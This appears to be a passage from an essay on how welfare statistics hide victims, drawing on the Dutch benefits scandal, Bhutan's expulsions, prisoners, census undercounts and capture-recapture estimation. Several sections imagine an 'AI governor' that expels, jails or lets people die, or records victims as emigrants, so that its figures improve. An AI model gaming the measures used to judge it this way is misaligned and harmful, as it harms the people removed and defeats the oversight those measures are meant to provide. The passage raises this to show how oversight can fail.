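From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had found correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a score. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but could not see what had caused the scores. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, writes that the government presented the system as an objective replacement for human discretion, but that the system treated low income and dual nationality as signs of deceit. He adds that such models usually learn from past enforcement, so they will give high risk scores to groups that officials used to investigate often.

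In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which it judged discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had used nationality when looking for organised fraud, and that in 2018 the tax authority still held the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, years after it should have deleted them.

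The model caused only part of the disaster. In the first case to become public, a fraud team suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of several hundred of its clients in 2014, without first establishing what any of them had done. The recovery rules were also so harsh that a missing receipt could ruin a family. Under milder rules, a wrong score or suspicion would have meant some paperwork for most families.

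### What the tax authority counted

O'Sullivan describes the system as instructed to recover as much money as possible, with no matching instruction to treat people fairly. Amnesty International, which studied the scandal in 2021, reported that the extra fraud work was meant to pay for itself out of the money it recovered. When results are counted this way, a false accusation looks like a success, because even if the mother in the example owed nothing, the wrongful demand still appeared as €12,000 for the treasury.

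Flint's statistic diluted the harm or left it out. The Dutch statistic counted the harm as a gain, so more wrongful repayment demands made the figures look better. No weighting or correction for small groups would have helped.

Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but it grew as the authorities looked more closely, and by 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000. In 2021 it estimated that about 70,000 children were affected. Nobody disputes that parents faced debts and accusations. They also lost homes, jobs and marriages. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, counted more than 2,000 children from affected families whom the authorities had placed in care. It compared these families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had made such placements more likely, though critics questioned whether the comparison families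 were similar enough.

Parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, did much of the early work of exposing this. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case, and that year a legal adviser inside the tax authority warned that it had acted wrongly. Little changed until two journalists, one from the newspaper *Trouw* and one from the broadcaster RTL, and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking for documents. Some parents who requested their own files received almost completely blacked-out pages. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that parliament and the courts had also failed the parents. The government resigned a month later.

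### Britain's trial

The British Department for Work and Pensions is now testing machine learning for a similar purpose. Its model helps select claims for Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit, for staff to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will make every decision and that such reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, so almost four out of five people are reviewed unnecessarily. That figure describes the review programme, and the department has not given the new model's own error rate. The group adds that earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreign nationals. Some of the model's criteria will stay secret because the department fears that fraudsters would exploit them.

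The department's headline measure is again about money. Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* puts overpayments at 3.3 per cent of benefit spending, which the department hopes to reduce to 2.8 per cent by 2028–29. The committee also reports that the department wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as having received too much, and pursued some of them for debts. The overpayment rate would not have revealed this error, because the carers were recorded as overpaid. A British case on the Dutch scale looks unlikely as long as a missing receipt doesn't cost a claimant a whole year's benefit, but outsiders will need to know what share of reviews find nothing wrong in each group, and so far they have only one figure for everybody.

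### Which measures would have raised the alarm

| Measure | Flint | The Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | No. Average lead in the samples was half the limit | No. Victims were about 0.5% of households |
| Minimum (worst case) | Yes, but it would also have set off alarms in cities without a general problem | Only if somebody counted debts to the state |
| Weighted index | Yes with all 71 samples, no with 69 | Barely |
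| Threshold | Yes with all 71 samples, no with 69 | Only with a floor under what families had left after repayments |
| Group comparison | Yes by address, hardly by ZIP code, no by race in 2014 alone | Yes, by nationality and income |

National income would not have fallen in the Dutch case, because the money went from families to the treasury. If a statistician had subtracted the repayments from families' incomes, and 0.5 per cent of households had lost half their income in the same year, mean income would have dropped by 0.25 per cent. The equally distributed equivalent income at ε = 2, the weight implicit in the World Bank's Prosperity Gap, would have dropped by 0.5 per cent, which a year of ordinary growth would hide. The real losses were spread over more than a decade, so the effect in any one year was probably even smaller.

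Income statistics normally ignore debt repayments, so a family with a normal salary and an empty bank account would not have looked poor, even if someone had checked the lowest incomes or used a poverty line. To see the harm early, someone had to count how many families the tax authority accused, how many of those accusations were correct and how both figures differed by nationality. The authority had most of this information in its files, but it had no reliable record of which accusations were false because it mostly didn't check.

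In both countries, the institution responsible for the harm was also the one best placed to measure it. Flint's residents could get independent evidence because anyone can fill a bottle at a tap and a local hospital had its own blood tests. Dutch parents had no similar evidence. Each family knew about its own debt, but only the tax authority could see that there were thousands of others. This may partly explain why the harm took about eighteen months to be exposed in Flint and most of a decade in the Netherlands.

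Even a well-chosen comparison needs enough people in each group. Babies fed on formula probably drank the most lead for their size in Flint. Kennedy and colleagues found elevated lead levels in one of 127 tests on children under one before the switch, and in five of 145 soon after it. The odds in these tests rose more than fourfold, but with so few tests the true change could be anything from a fall by half to a 39-fold increase.

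## What every measure misses when the victims are not counted

An average, a minimum and a poverty count all miss the 10,000 people at 10 if those people are not in the data. If the AI governor has expelled them, keeps them in prisons that surveys don't cover, or has let them die, a statistics office that measures only the remaining 990,000 people gets the results in the last column.

| Measure | The 10,000 are in the data | The 10,000 are missing |
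|---|---|---|
| Mean | 69.4 | 70 |
| Minimum | 10 | 70 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, ε = 2 | 66.0 | 70 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.009 | 0 |
| Headcount below 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Gap between the two groups | 60 points | No second group to compare |

A society in which the governor had really brought everyone to 70 would have the same figures. Utilitarians, prioritarians and followers of maximin would all approve of this governor.

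An average rises whenever people below it drop out. If a share p of the population stands at level v and the mean is μ, leaving them out raises the mean by

p × (μ − v) / (1 − p)

which in the example is 0.01 × 59.4 / 0.99, or 0.6 points. The total falls when the 10,000 go, but about 1,430 births at a wellbeing of 70 would make up the difference.

Governments seldom remove people in order to improve a statistic. They have other motives, and the better figures are a by-product.

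### Gross national happiness

In the early 1990s Bhutan drove out about 100,000 Nepali speakers, known as Lhotshampa. Its king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, had coined the phrase "gross national happiness" after coming to the throne in 1972 and had declared it morally superior to gross national product, as Meier and Chakrabarti (2016) recount in *The Paradox of Happiness*.

The expulsions followed a census in 1988. East Asia Forum's *Finding a future for minorities in Bhutan’s emerging democracy* reports that officials applied it strictly only in the south, where most Nepali speakers lived, and sorted people into citizens and non-citizens, sometimes within one family. *Bhutanese refugees in Nepal* (Shankar and Adhikari, 2024) reports that the census found a Nepali majority in the southern districts, and that the government then expelled those who could not prove their citizenship. The census therefore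 helped determine who would be missing from later population counts.

Up to a sixth of Bhutan's population left. Human Rights Watch concluded that the state had arbitrarily taken away the citizenship of tens of thousands of ethnic Nepalis, and that some of them were then expelled while others fled a campaign of arrests. Bhutan's government attributes the problem to illegal immigration and maintains that people left willingly. Its officials had them sign forms saying so and asked them to "show their teeth" in photographs as evidence that they were happy to go. But a signature proves little if the person signing has reason to fear prison, and for years exiled groups sent the king birthday greetings and asked to come home, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary departure.

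### What the happiness index covers

Bhutan later turned the king's phrase into an index, based on surveys of people living in the country. It uses 33 indicators in nine domains, among them health, education, time use, psychological wellbeing and good governance, and combines them by the Alkire-Foster method. A person counts as happy if they have enough in at least 66 per cent of the indicators, by weight. The index is

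GNH = H + (1 − H) × S

where H is the share of people who are happy and S is the average share of indicators in which everyone else has enough. In 2022 H was 0.481 and the index was 0.781, so S must have been about 0.58.

This design concentrates on people who fall short, because the index rises when an unhappy person gains in one more indicator but not when a happy person does. OPHI's *Beyond GDP* (2023) gives index values of 0.743 for 2010, 0.756 for 2015 and 0.781 for 2022, and reports that 6.4 per cent of people were in the lowest of four categories, "unhappy", in 2022. The survey covers only Bhutan, so that figure could not include any of the refugees in Nepal.

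A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the 2010 survey had also covered 100,000 people whom Bhutan had expelled, and that they had enough in only 30 per cent of the indicators. Bhutan then had about 700,000 residents, so the index would have been

(700,000 × 0.743 + 100,000 × 0.30) / 800,000 = 0.69

The 30 per cent figure is invented, and many refugees had already moved to richer countries by 2010. The calculation also concerns only the level of the index. The expulsions ended long before the first of these surveys, so they cannot explain the rise from 2010 to 2022, which may be entirely real. Bhutan had 50 doctors in 2002 and 244 in 2014, and Meier and Chakrabarti note that its maternal death rate is well below the regional average.

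The index also provides little information about the Nepali speakers who stayed, about a quarter of the population by Bhutan's own estimate. The government publishes results by age, district, gender and occupation but not by ethnicity, religion or language. District is a partial substitute, since many Nepali speakers live in the south. Meier and Chakrabarti find that regional gaps in food security, clean water and health care closely resemble the distribution of minorities, though the government blames difficult terrain. Without figures by ethnicity, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

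Even those figures would depend on candid answers. East Asia Forum reports that, according to exiles, relatives in Bhutan will not discuss the subject by phone or email for fear of retribution. People that cautious may also hesitate to tell a government interviewer that they are unhappy.

### Deported to Bhutan

From 2007, a UN-led programme moved most of the refugees out of Nepal. Nearly 113,000 have settled in Western countries, according to The Straits Times' *Nepal court jails 2 former ministers, 14 others over refugee scam*, and the United States took by far the most.

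In March 2025 the United States began deporting some of them to Bhutan. In *Forced from Bhutan, deported by the US*, Harvey and Ghimire follow Ramesh Sanyasi, who was born in a camp in Nepal and moved to America at 10. A court convicted him of using a vehicle without permission and giving police a false ID. After he spent eight months in jail, the United States deported him to Bhutan, where he had never lived. He says officials there took him and two others to the Indian border, gave each of them 30,000 rupees (about $350) and paid someone to drive them towards Nepal. Smugglers then got them across a river to the camps. He has no papers, so he cannot withdraw the money relatives send him.

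Bhutan's foreign ministry could not be reached for comment, so this account relies on deportees, campaigners and Nepali officials, who agree on the main points. Nepal arrested four of the deportees for crossing the border illegally and ordered their deportation, but its head of immigration admitted there was nowhere to send them.

American records make these people hard to find. In *Bureaucratic Blindspot*, Neikirk analysed the immigration service's data from September 2023 to October 2025. The data has no "stateless" option under citizenship, so she had to identify the refugees from their dates and places of birth, recorded citizenship and years of arrival. She found 82 Bhutanese among 377,067 arrests, and 66 people whom the United States had removed to Bhutan, which the data listed as their country of citizenship. All 66 had criminal convictions, ranging from sexual offences to shoplifting.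 Neikirk calls the missing category a "statistical blindness" and warns that judges who don't know someone is stateless may not recognise the danger of sending them to Bhutan.

*In danger of statelessness, Bhutanese refugees build power against deportation* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the number of deportees had passed 75 by September 2026. In June, Bhutan had released two political prisoners after more than 18 years. Both had grown up in the camps in Nepal, but *Banished after release, jailed Bhutanese can’t return* (The Kathmandu Post, 2026) reports that Bhutan gave them no release documents and that they were stuck at the Indian border, unable to enter Nepal.

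Another 6,365 refugees remain in eastern Nepal, according to UA.News' *In Nepal, 6,365 refugees from Bhutan remain without legal status*. They include many elderly and disabled people, as well as young people born there. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s remaining Bhutanese refugees seek legal recognition* (2026) describes them as still shut out of jobs and banking after three decades. Bhutan's statistics leave them out because they live abroad. Nepal has not recognised them as its own people either, so neither government is accountable for how they live.

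### Prisoners and household surveys

A government can also remove people from its figures without sending them abroad. Most surveys of incomes, jobs and wellbeing start from a list of homes, so they miss anyone who lives in a prison, a psychiatric hospital or a nursing home. The Current Population Survey, which the United States uses to calculate its unemployment rate, excludes all three groups.

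Leaving people in institutions out of a household survey hardly matters for most groups, because few of their members are in institutions. The sociologist Becky Pettit argues in *Invisible Men* (2012) that it matters a great deal for young Black men in America. She combined the household survey with surveys of people in prisons and jails and recalculated the statistics for 2008. Including inmates raised the share of Black men aged 20 to 34 who had not finished high school from about 13.5 per cent to about 19 per cent.

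The effect on employment is larger. Pettit and Bruce Western calculated that of every 100 young Black men who had not finished high school, 37 were behind bars and only 26 had a job. A household survey reaches the other 63, so it would report an employment rate of

26 / 63 = 41 per cent

If the state locked up another 13 of the jobless men, the reported employment rate would rise to 26 out of 50, or 52 per cent, although nobody had found work. Rising imprisonment can therefore look like progress, as it did in America during decades when people used these surveys to judge whether Black men were catching up.

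Economists reasonably leave prisoners out of unemployment figures, which are meant to show how many people could take a job but can't find one. It is a mistake, though, to judge how a whole group is doing by those figures. The distortion is probably smaller now than in 2008, because American imprisonment rates for Black men have fallen considerably since then.

An AI governor that jailed its critics would get the same benefit. If the 10,000 in the example society were in prison and the office surveyed only homes, its figures would match the last column of the first table. The governor's prison records would list all of them, but the survey would still miss them unless someone added those records.

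### An accurate total

A census tries to count everyone, including prisoners, but can still miss some groups much more often than others. The US Census Bureau checked its 2020 count by interviewing a separate sample of households and comparing their answers with the census records. The net error is the census count minus the estimated true population, as a share of that estimate.

| Group | Net error in the 2020 census |
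|---|---|
| Whole population | −0.24% |
| Asian | +2.62% |
| White, not Hispanic | +1.64% |
| Black | −3.30% |
| Hispanic | −4.99% |
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −5.64% |

The census's national error is an average in which overcounts of white and Asian people offset undercounts of Black, Hispanic and Native people. The result is too small to distinguish from zero, so the census looks excellent by that measure.

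The gross errors were much bigger. The bureau estimated that the census had omitted 18.8 million people. The total also included 7.2 million duplicate or otherwise wrong records, and 10.9 million that the bureau had filled in statistically because it had too little information, which together offset most of the omissions. The filled-in records probably represent many of the 18.8 million people, so not all of them were missing from the total, but nobody had collected their answers.

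Undercounts directly harm the people concerned, since the United States uses the census to allot seats in Congress and distribute federal money. An undercount's effect on measures of wellbeing depends on who is missing. If 5.64 per cent of a group are missing and they are 20 points worse off than the members who were counted, the group's measured average is about 1.1 points too high.

In the example society of 10,000, missing 5.64 per cent of people would mean missing 564. The minimum would still be 10, and the headcount would be 0.94 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Ordinary undercounting would not hide the harm from a judge who looked at the worst-off unless the census missed the same people whom the governor had ruined. That could easily happen on a small scale, because losing a home makes someone both badly off and harder to count.

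The bureau's check doesn't cover people in prisons, nursing homes or shelters, and there is no comparable estimate of how many of them the census missed.

### A grant with an online form

Officials often know people only through the services they use, and then a person who cannot apply for them is missing from the figures. South Africa has been arguing in court about this since 2023.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, now pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults with almost no other income. From April 2022 people could apply only online. An automated system checked their bank accounts and government databases for signs of income, and in many cases its decision was final. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that any deposit could count as income,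 even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The government had estimated that the grant was meant for about 18.3 million people, but the number who received it fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. An AI governor that measured destitution by the number of recipients would have concluded that it had fallen by almost two thirds.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria found several of the rules unconstitutional, including the restriction to online applications and the automated checks. He found that the "ulterior purpose" of requiring online applications, as quoted in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026), was to reduce the number of people who took up the grant.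 He wrote that the agencies had kept within their budget by using procedural barriers against people who qualified.

The government appealed, and the court's order has changed little in practice so far. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, a report for the news agency GroundUp, covers the Supreme Court of Appeal hearing on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, which it called unaffordable. The government describes its checks as due diligence against paying the wrong people, and it offers kiosks and other help to those who struggle to apply. The judges asked whether that help was enough for people who could not afford a phone, and reserved judgment. About nine million people are now approved for the grant, far more than in 2022.

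Campaigners say that online-only applications shut out about 14 per cent of the people who qualify, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). If they are right, and 18.3 million people still qualify, about 2.6 million are shut out. These people don't lower the approval rate, because they never applied. If 100 people qualify, 14 of them cannot get online, and the checks work perfectly for the other 86, the agency can truthfully report that it approved every eligible applicant.

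The campaigners also claim that the database checks wrongly exclude people 33 per cent of the time and that 99 per cent of appeals fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If the checks are wrong that often, the failure rate suggests that appeals repeat the original mistakes, though on its own it could mean that nearly all the original decisions were right. Both figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and the government disputes the whole case.

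People without internet access still have homes, so a national household survey can find them even though the grant agency has no record of them. This makes them much easier to count than refugees or prisoners. But a survey takes months, and an AI governor that adjusted its policies every day might rely on its own application records instead.

### When the poor die

*A Theory of Justice* and most of the literature on distribution compare only living people. Ordinary poverty statistics also count only the living, so measured poverty goes down when a poor person dies. *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2003) calls this a glaring paradox.

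In one thought experiment, two populations of the same size each have two poor people, one poorer than the other. Everyone in population A lives for two periods, but the poorest person in population B dies after one. Poverty is the same in both populations during the first period. In the second period, every standard measure shows less poverty in B, where the poorest person has died. Giving extra weight to the very poor makes this apparent improvement larger, because the person with the most weight is no longer counted.

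The same problem affects averages. Kanbur and Mukherjee cite the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that average utilitarianism ends up recommending the death of everyone below the mean. Their deaths would raise the mean, and some of the survivors would then fall below it. Few utilitarians would accept this, and most avoid it by counting total utility or the years of life that the dead lose.

This problem also matters outside philosophy, because the poor die younger than the rich almost everywhere. If a health service stopped treating its poorest patients, more of them would die, and the poverty rate would eventually fall.

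### Keeping the dead in the count

Kanbur and Mukherjee propose that statisticians go on counting people after they die. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a normal lifespan L, for instance 80 years.
2. Count everyone born within the last L years, whether they are alive or not. This is the "relevant set".
3. Give each dead person an income for the years that they should still have had.

They first show how it works in a simple world, where incomes never change and each person who dies is replaced by one other person with the same income. If people at income yᵢ live for lᵢ years, the adjusted version of the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke measure is

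P = (1/N) × Σ I(L/lᵢ) × ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α

Here z is the poverty line, the sum runs over the poor, I(x) rounds x up to a whole number, and N is the size of the relevant set.

In a group of ten living people, two are poor. The poor live to 40 and the others to 80. If the normal lifespan, L, is set at 80, each poor person counts twice, once for themselves and once for someone who would still be alive with a normal lifespan. The headcount is then four poor people out of 12, or 33 per cent, instead of 20 per cent. If the poor died at age 20, it would be 50 per cent, while the ordinary headcount would still be 20 per cent.

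The rounding makes this version crude, because a person who dies at 79 counts as much as one who dies at 40. Their fuller version works with years of life. In one example the normal lifespan is 100, living people all have at least a subsistence income, and the dead have none. In the first population 20 per cent are poor and die at 50. In the second 15 per cent are poor and die at 30. The average shortfall is

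20% × (1 − 50/100) = 10%

15% × (1 − 30/100) = 10.5%

so the second population is worse off, although fewer of its members are poor.

The results depend on the choice of L, and Kanbur and Mukherjee warn that lowering it from 80 to 70 can change how populations rank. The results also depend on the income assigned to the dead. If it equals the person's income in life, a death leaves measured poverty unchanged. Kanbur and Mukherjee prefer to assign a lower income, so that a death increases measured poverty. Other economists have suggested using the income at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying.

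Early deaths are common enough to affect global estimates of deprivation. *Too Young to Die* proposes two further measures that combine poverty with premature death. In an earlier version, Baland and Decerf estimated that leaving out such deaths understated the world's total deprivation in 2014 by at least 30 per cent. Including them also changed how countries ranked and showed that some that seemed to be improving were getting worse.

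### The example society with its dead

Suppose the 10,000 have died and the statistics office keeps them in the data at zero. The mean is then

(990,000 × 70 + 10,000 × 0) / 1,000,000 = 69.3

instead of 70, and the minimum is 0 instead of 70. The headcount goes back to 1 per cent and the Gini coefficient to 0.01. Judges who trust the mean and judges who look at the minimum disagree again.

For prioritarians, zero causes the same technical problem as in the UN's inequality-adjusted index. At ε = 1 or above, one early death would reduce the equally distributed equivalent to zero, so every real society would score zero. Kanbur and Mukherjee avoid this by requiring a positive income for the dead, using zero only to simplify an example. But at ε = 2 the verdict depends on the value assigned to the dead, which nobody can observe. If they are assigned 5, the equivalent is about 62 and the governor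 passes, since everyone began at 60. If they are assigned 1, it is about 41 and the governor fails. The threshold is just under 4.

The minimum has a similar weakness. Some people will die young under any government, and if each of them counts as zero, the minimum is zero under every governor, murderous or good. A judge could compare the number of early deaths with the number expected under a decent government, but would then have to estimate how many deaths a decent government could have prevented.

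### Keeping the expelled in the count

In a brief discussion of emigration, Kanbur and Mukherjee tentatively suggest filling in an emigrant's missing years with an income exactly at the poverty line, so that the emigrant makes measured poverty neither deeper nor shallower. That seems fair for a nurse who moves abroad for better pay. But if a government has driven out 100,000 people, the rule counts each of them as having just enough to live on, even if they are in a camp with nothing.

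An outside judge could instead list everyone who lived in the example society on the day the AI governor took over and follow them wherever they went. If the 10,000 were now in camps at a level of 10, the mean would be 69.4 and the minimum 10, the same as if they had never left, so expelling them would not improve either figure.

Including refugees in the average of the country that expelled them works less well if they later prosper. Many of the Bhutanese refugees who settled in America probably earn more than they would have at home, so including them could raise Bhutan's average income and give Bhutan credit for what another country did. A separate count of the people a government has expelled avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how well they live afterwards.

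## Whether uncounted people can be found

A random survey is the obvious way to look for people who are doing badly, but it can easily miss a small group. Suppose that one person in a thousand belongs to the group and that a statistics office interviews 1,000 people. The chance that it meets none of them is

(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

or 37 per cent, even if everyone answers. In the example society of one million, the group would have 1,000 members. An office that met none of them couldn't conclude much, because by a common rule of thumb, a group that never turns up among n people may still make up as much as 3/n of the population. Here that would be 3,000 people.

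A survey of 3,000 would include at least one member of the group about 95 per cent of the time, but a single very low score looks like a clerk's mistake. To reach about 30 of them, the office would have to interview 30,000 people. Victims may also be less willing to take part. If they are half as likely as others to do so, a survey with 1,000 respondents misses all of them 61 per cent of the time. And if they live somewhere the survey leaves out, such as a camp or a prison, a larger sample doesn't help.

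### Overlapping lists

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many people are missing without meeting them. Suppose a charity has a list of 200 people whom the AI governor has made homeless, a hospital has a list of 150, and 30 names are on both. The charity therefore knows 30 of the hospital's 150 patients, or one in five. If it knows one in five of all the homeless people too, there must be 1,000 of them. In general, with n₁ and n₂ names on the lists and m in common,

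N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different people, so 680 are on neither.

Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count fish. When statisticians apply it to human populations, they usually call it multiple systems estimation. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, trace the idea to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661. They also describe two centuries of argument about it, beginning with the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who gave up the method after a critic questioned its assumptions.

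The main assumption is that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. If the charity sends people to the hospital, more names appear on both lists and the estimate is too low. With 60 names in common, the estimate would be 500. If the charity's clients stay healthy because they have a bed, fewer names appear on both lists and the estimate is too high. With 15 in common, it would be 2,000.

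Lists can also depend on each other because they share a source. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* used three lists to estimate how many protesters had died, and two of the lists drew on social media. The paper also warns that deaths in small towns may not have reached any list.

Some victims are easier to find than others. Binette and Steorts prove that in large samples with two otherwise independent lists, such differences can make the estimate too low but never too high. Suppose that half of 1,000 victims have a 35 per cent chance of being on each list, and the other half have a 5 per cent chance. Each list then has about 200 names, with 62.5 in common on average, and the estimate is 640. If the second half had no chance of being on any list, the estimate would include only the first half.

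With three lists, statisticians can allow for links between any two of them. They then have to assume that the link between lists A and B is equally strong among people on list C and people not on it. The estimated number of people on no list is

n₀ = (n_ABC × n_A × n_B × n_C) / (n_AB × n_AC × n_BC)

where n_A is the number of people on list A only, n_AB the number on A and B but not C, and so on. No data can test this assumption, because it concerns people whom nobody recorded. A third list does reduce the error from differences in visibility, but Binette and Steorts find that going from three lists to six hardly helps. In one of their models, three quarters of the population are on no list, people differ moderately in how visible they are, and the estimate comes out at half the true number.

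### Modern slavery in Britain

The British government used this method to estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. Police forces, local authorities, charities, other organisations and members of the public had reported 2,744 different people, of whom only 221 appeared on more than one list, so the estimate implied roughly three unknown victims for every known one. The estimate formed part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

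In 2019 Whitehead and colleagues published a critique of such studies that questioned their assumptions, robustness and accuracy. Researchers who had carried out the studies replied, and the argument continued in print into 2020. Bernard Silverman, the statistician who had produced the British figure, examined its stability in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019). He found that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers, and that other methods of choosing a model might pick one of those.

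Binette and Steorts show that a very small change in a method's settings can greatly change its estimate. One method links two lists in its model only if the evidence for a link passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.02, the method estimates between 10,000 and 15,000 victims. Lowering the threshold very slightly widens the range to between 10,000 and 30,000. Both ranges start far above 2,744, so the conclusion that most victims were unknown seems safer than any particular total.

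Binette and Steorts also tested the method where they already knew the answer. Local authorities had listed 94 of the British victims, and 40 of these were on other lists too. They used the 40 to estimate the total, then compared the estimate with the true figure of 94. They did the same with ten other lists from Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. Leaving out one case with no overlap to work from, the best of four methods gave a range that included the true number about nine times in ten, and the worst did so six times in ten. All four tended to underestimate. These results are encouraging, but everybody in the tests was already on at least one list, so the tests can't show how well the method works for people whom every organisation has missed.

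### Peru's dead

In Peru, some of the missing names were later found. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated the war of 1980 to 2000 between the state and the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path. The lists it used documented 21,951 people killed or disappeared, and in 2003 it estimated the true number at 69,280. Three years later the government published another list. According to *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019), the new and older lists together documented 34,962 victims. The original lists had missed about 13,000 of them.

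The total is still disputed because the original lists covered different victims. The commission's list contained 9,034 of the 9,336 people recorded as killed by Shining Path, while one human rights group blamed the state for 92.5 per cent of the deaths it had recorded. The lists overlapped too little for the commission to estimate the number of Shining Path's victims directly, so it used an indirect method. The economist Silvio Rendón argued in 2019 that this method had inflated the figure. He put the total at about 48,000 and concluded that the state had killed more people than Shining Path.

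Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, who had all worked on the commission's estimate, used the new list and reached the opposite conclusion about who had killed more. Their cautious model gives 58,234 deaths (range 56,741 to 61,289), and their more liberal one gives 65,958 (range 61,462 to 75,387). The ranges don't overlap, so the choice of model matters more than either model's margin of error.

Later researchers have tried to relax the assumptions. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) treats the lists as independent only among victims with similar recorded characteristics, such as where they were killed. This works only if every kind of victim has a reasonable chance of appearing in the relevant combinations of lists. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) finds that this condition strongly affects the Peruvian estimates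 and says that applied work often overlooks it.

### Missing women

Demographers can also detect that people are missing without knowing their names, if they know what a population should look like. In 1990 Sen noticed that several Asian countries had far fewer women than men and estimated that more than 100 million women were missing. The Association for Asian Studies' *Asia's Missing Millions* explains that he worked from records that governments had collected themselves.

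Slightly more boys than girls are born almost everywhere, but women tend to live longer if they get similar food and medical care. The calculation compares the actual number of women with the number to expect under such conditions:

missing women = (number of men × expected ratio of women to men) − actual number of women

Green Left's *100 Million women are missing* gives ratios from around 1990, when India had 93.3 women for every 100 men. India then had roughly 440 million men, and the estimated number of missing women depends on the expected ratio.

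| Expected women per 100 men | Missing women in India |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 million |
| 102 | 38 million |
| 105 | 51 million |

Europe's ratio of about 105 is too high for India, because a fast-growing country has many children, and boys outnumber girls among children. Sen later used the ratio in sub-Saharan Africa, about 102. The demographer Ansley Coale allowed for age structure more carefully and estimated that only about 60 million women were missing worldwide. Stephan Klasen later revised the method and got 89 million.

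Researchers also disagreed about the cause. In 2005 the economist Emily Oster argued that hepatitis B, which seemed to make parents more likely to have sons, explained nearly half of the gap. She withdrew the claim three years later, after data from China failed to support it. Poverty alone doesn't explain the gap either. A letter in The New York Review of Books replying to Sen cited the poor Indian state of Kerala, which had 103 women for every 100 men. Many men had left Kerala to work elsewhere, which raises the ratio, but women there also had a longer life expectancy, 68 years compared with 64 for men.

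Sen attributed the missing women to neglect. Douthat (2011), in *160 Million and Counting*, points out that Sen's essay did not mention abortion, which became central to the subject later, as scans let parents learn the sex of a fetus. Douthat puts the number of missing women at more than 160 million. This total includes both girls who died because their families or hospitals neglected them and girls who were never born, and so never registered, because their parents ended the pregnancy. People who accept the total can therefore still disagree about how many victims it includes.

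Some of the girls missing from China's population figures were alive. Parents who had exceeded their birth quota sometimes didn't register a daughter because they had reason to fear the officials who did the counting. In 2016 the researchers Yaojiang Shi and John Kennedy argued that millions of these girls had appeared in later censuses.

The method works for women because biology supplies an expected ratio. Nothing similar exists for dissenters or for people who sleep rough. A judge could still check the population as a whole:

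expected population = last count + births − deaths + arrivals − departures

If the example society of one million people recorded as many births as deaths and no migration, but a new census found only 990,000 people, 10,000 would be unaccounted for. However, a census can easily be wrong by 1 per cent, and a governor could hide the discrepancy by recording its victims as emigrants.

### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, has about 26 million people, some 45 per cent of them Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. According to official figures, its economy grew by 7 per cent in 2021, and disposable income per head rose by 8 per cent in towns and 10.8 per cent in the countryside. State media reported that 2.3 million people had escaped poverty between 2014 and 2018. According to Chinese white papers, life expectancy has risen from about 30 years in 1949 to more than 70. The UN's human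 rights office cites the economic figures in an assessment that also describes mass detention (OHCHR, 2022).

From 2017 the authorities sent large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims to "Vocational Education and Training Centres". The government calls the centres schools and says they turned people away from extremism after years of terrorist attacks. None of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed had been free to leave, and most had stayed for between two and 18 months. Reasons for sending people there included wearing a veil, having too many children and downloading WhatsApp.

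The government has never published the number of people held because, it says, they are "continuously coming and going". Outside estimates range from tens of thousands to over a million. Even a million would be less than 4 per cent of the region's population. If a million people earning the average income had lost all of it, the region's average would have fallen by about 4 per cent. One year of growth at the 2021 rate would more than make up for that fall.

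Evidence of the detentions comes from several directions:

- Satellite images show many new or larger compounds with high walls, watchtowers and barbed wire. The Urumqi No. 3 Detention Centre grew from 40 buildings in 2018 to 92 in 2020.
- Leaked police spreadsheets from Konasheher county cover about 286,000 people, nearly the whole population. They indicate that the authorities were holding more than 12 per cent of adults from ethnic minorities in 2018.
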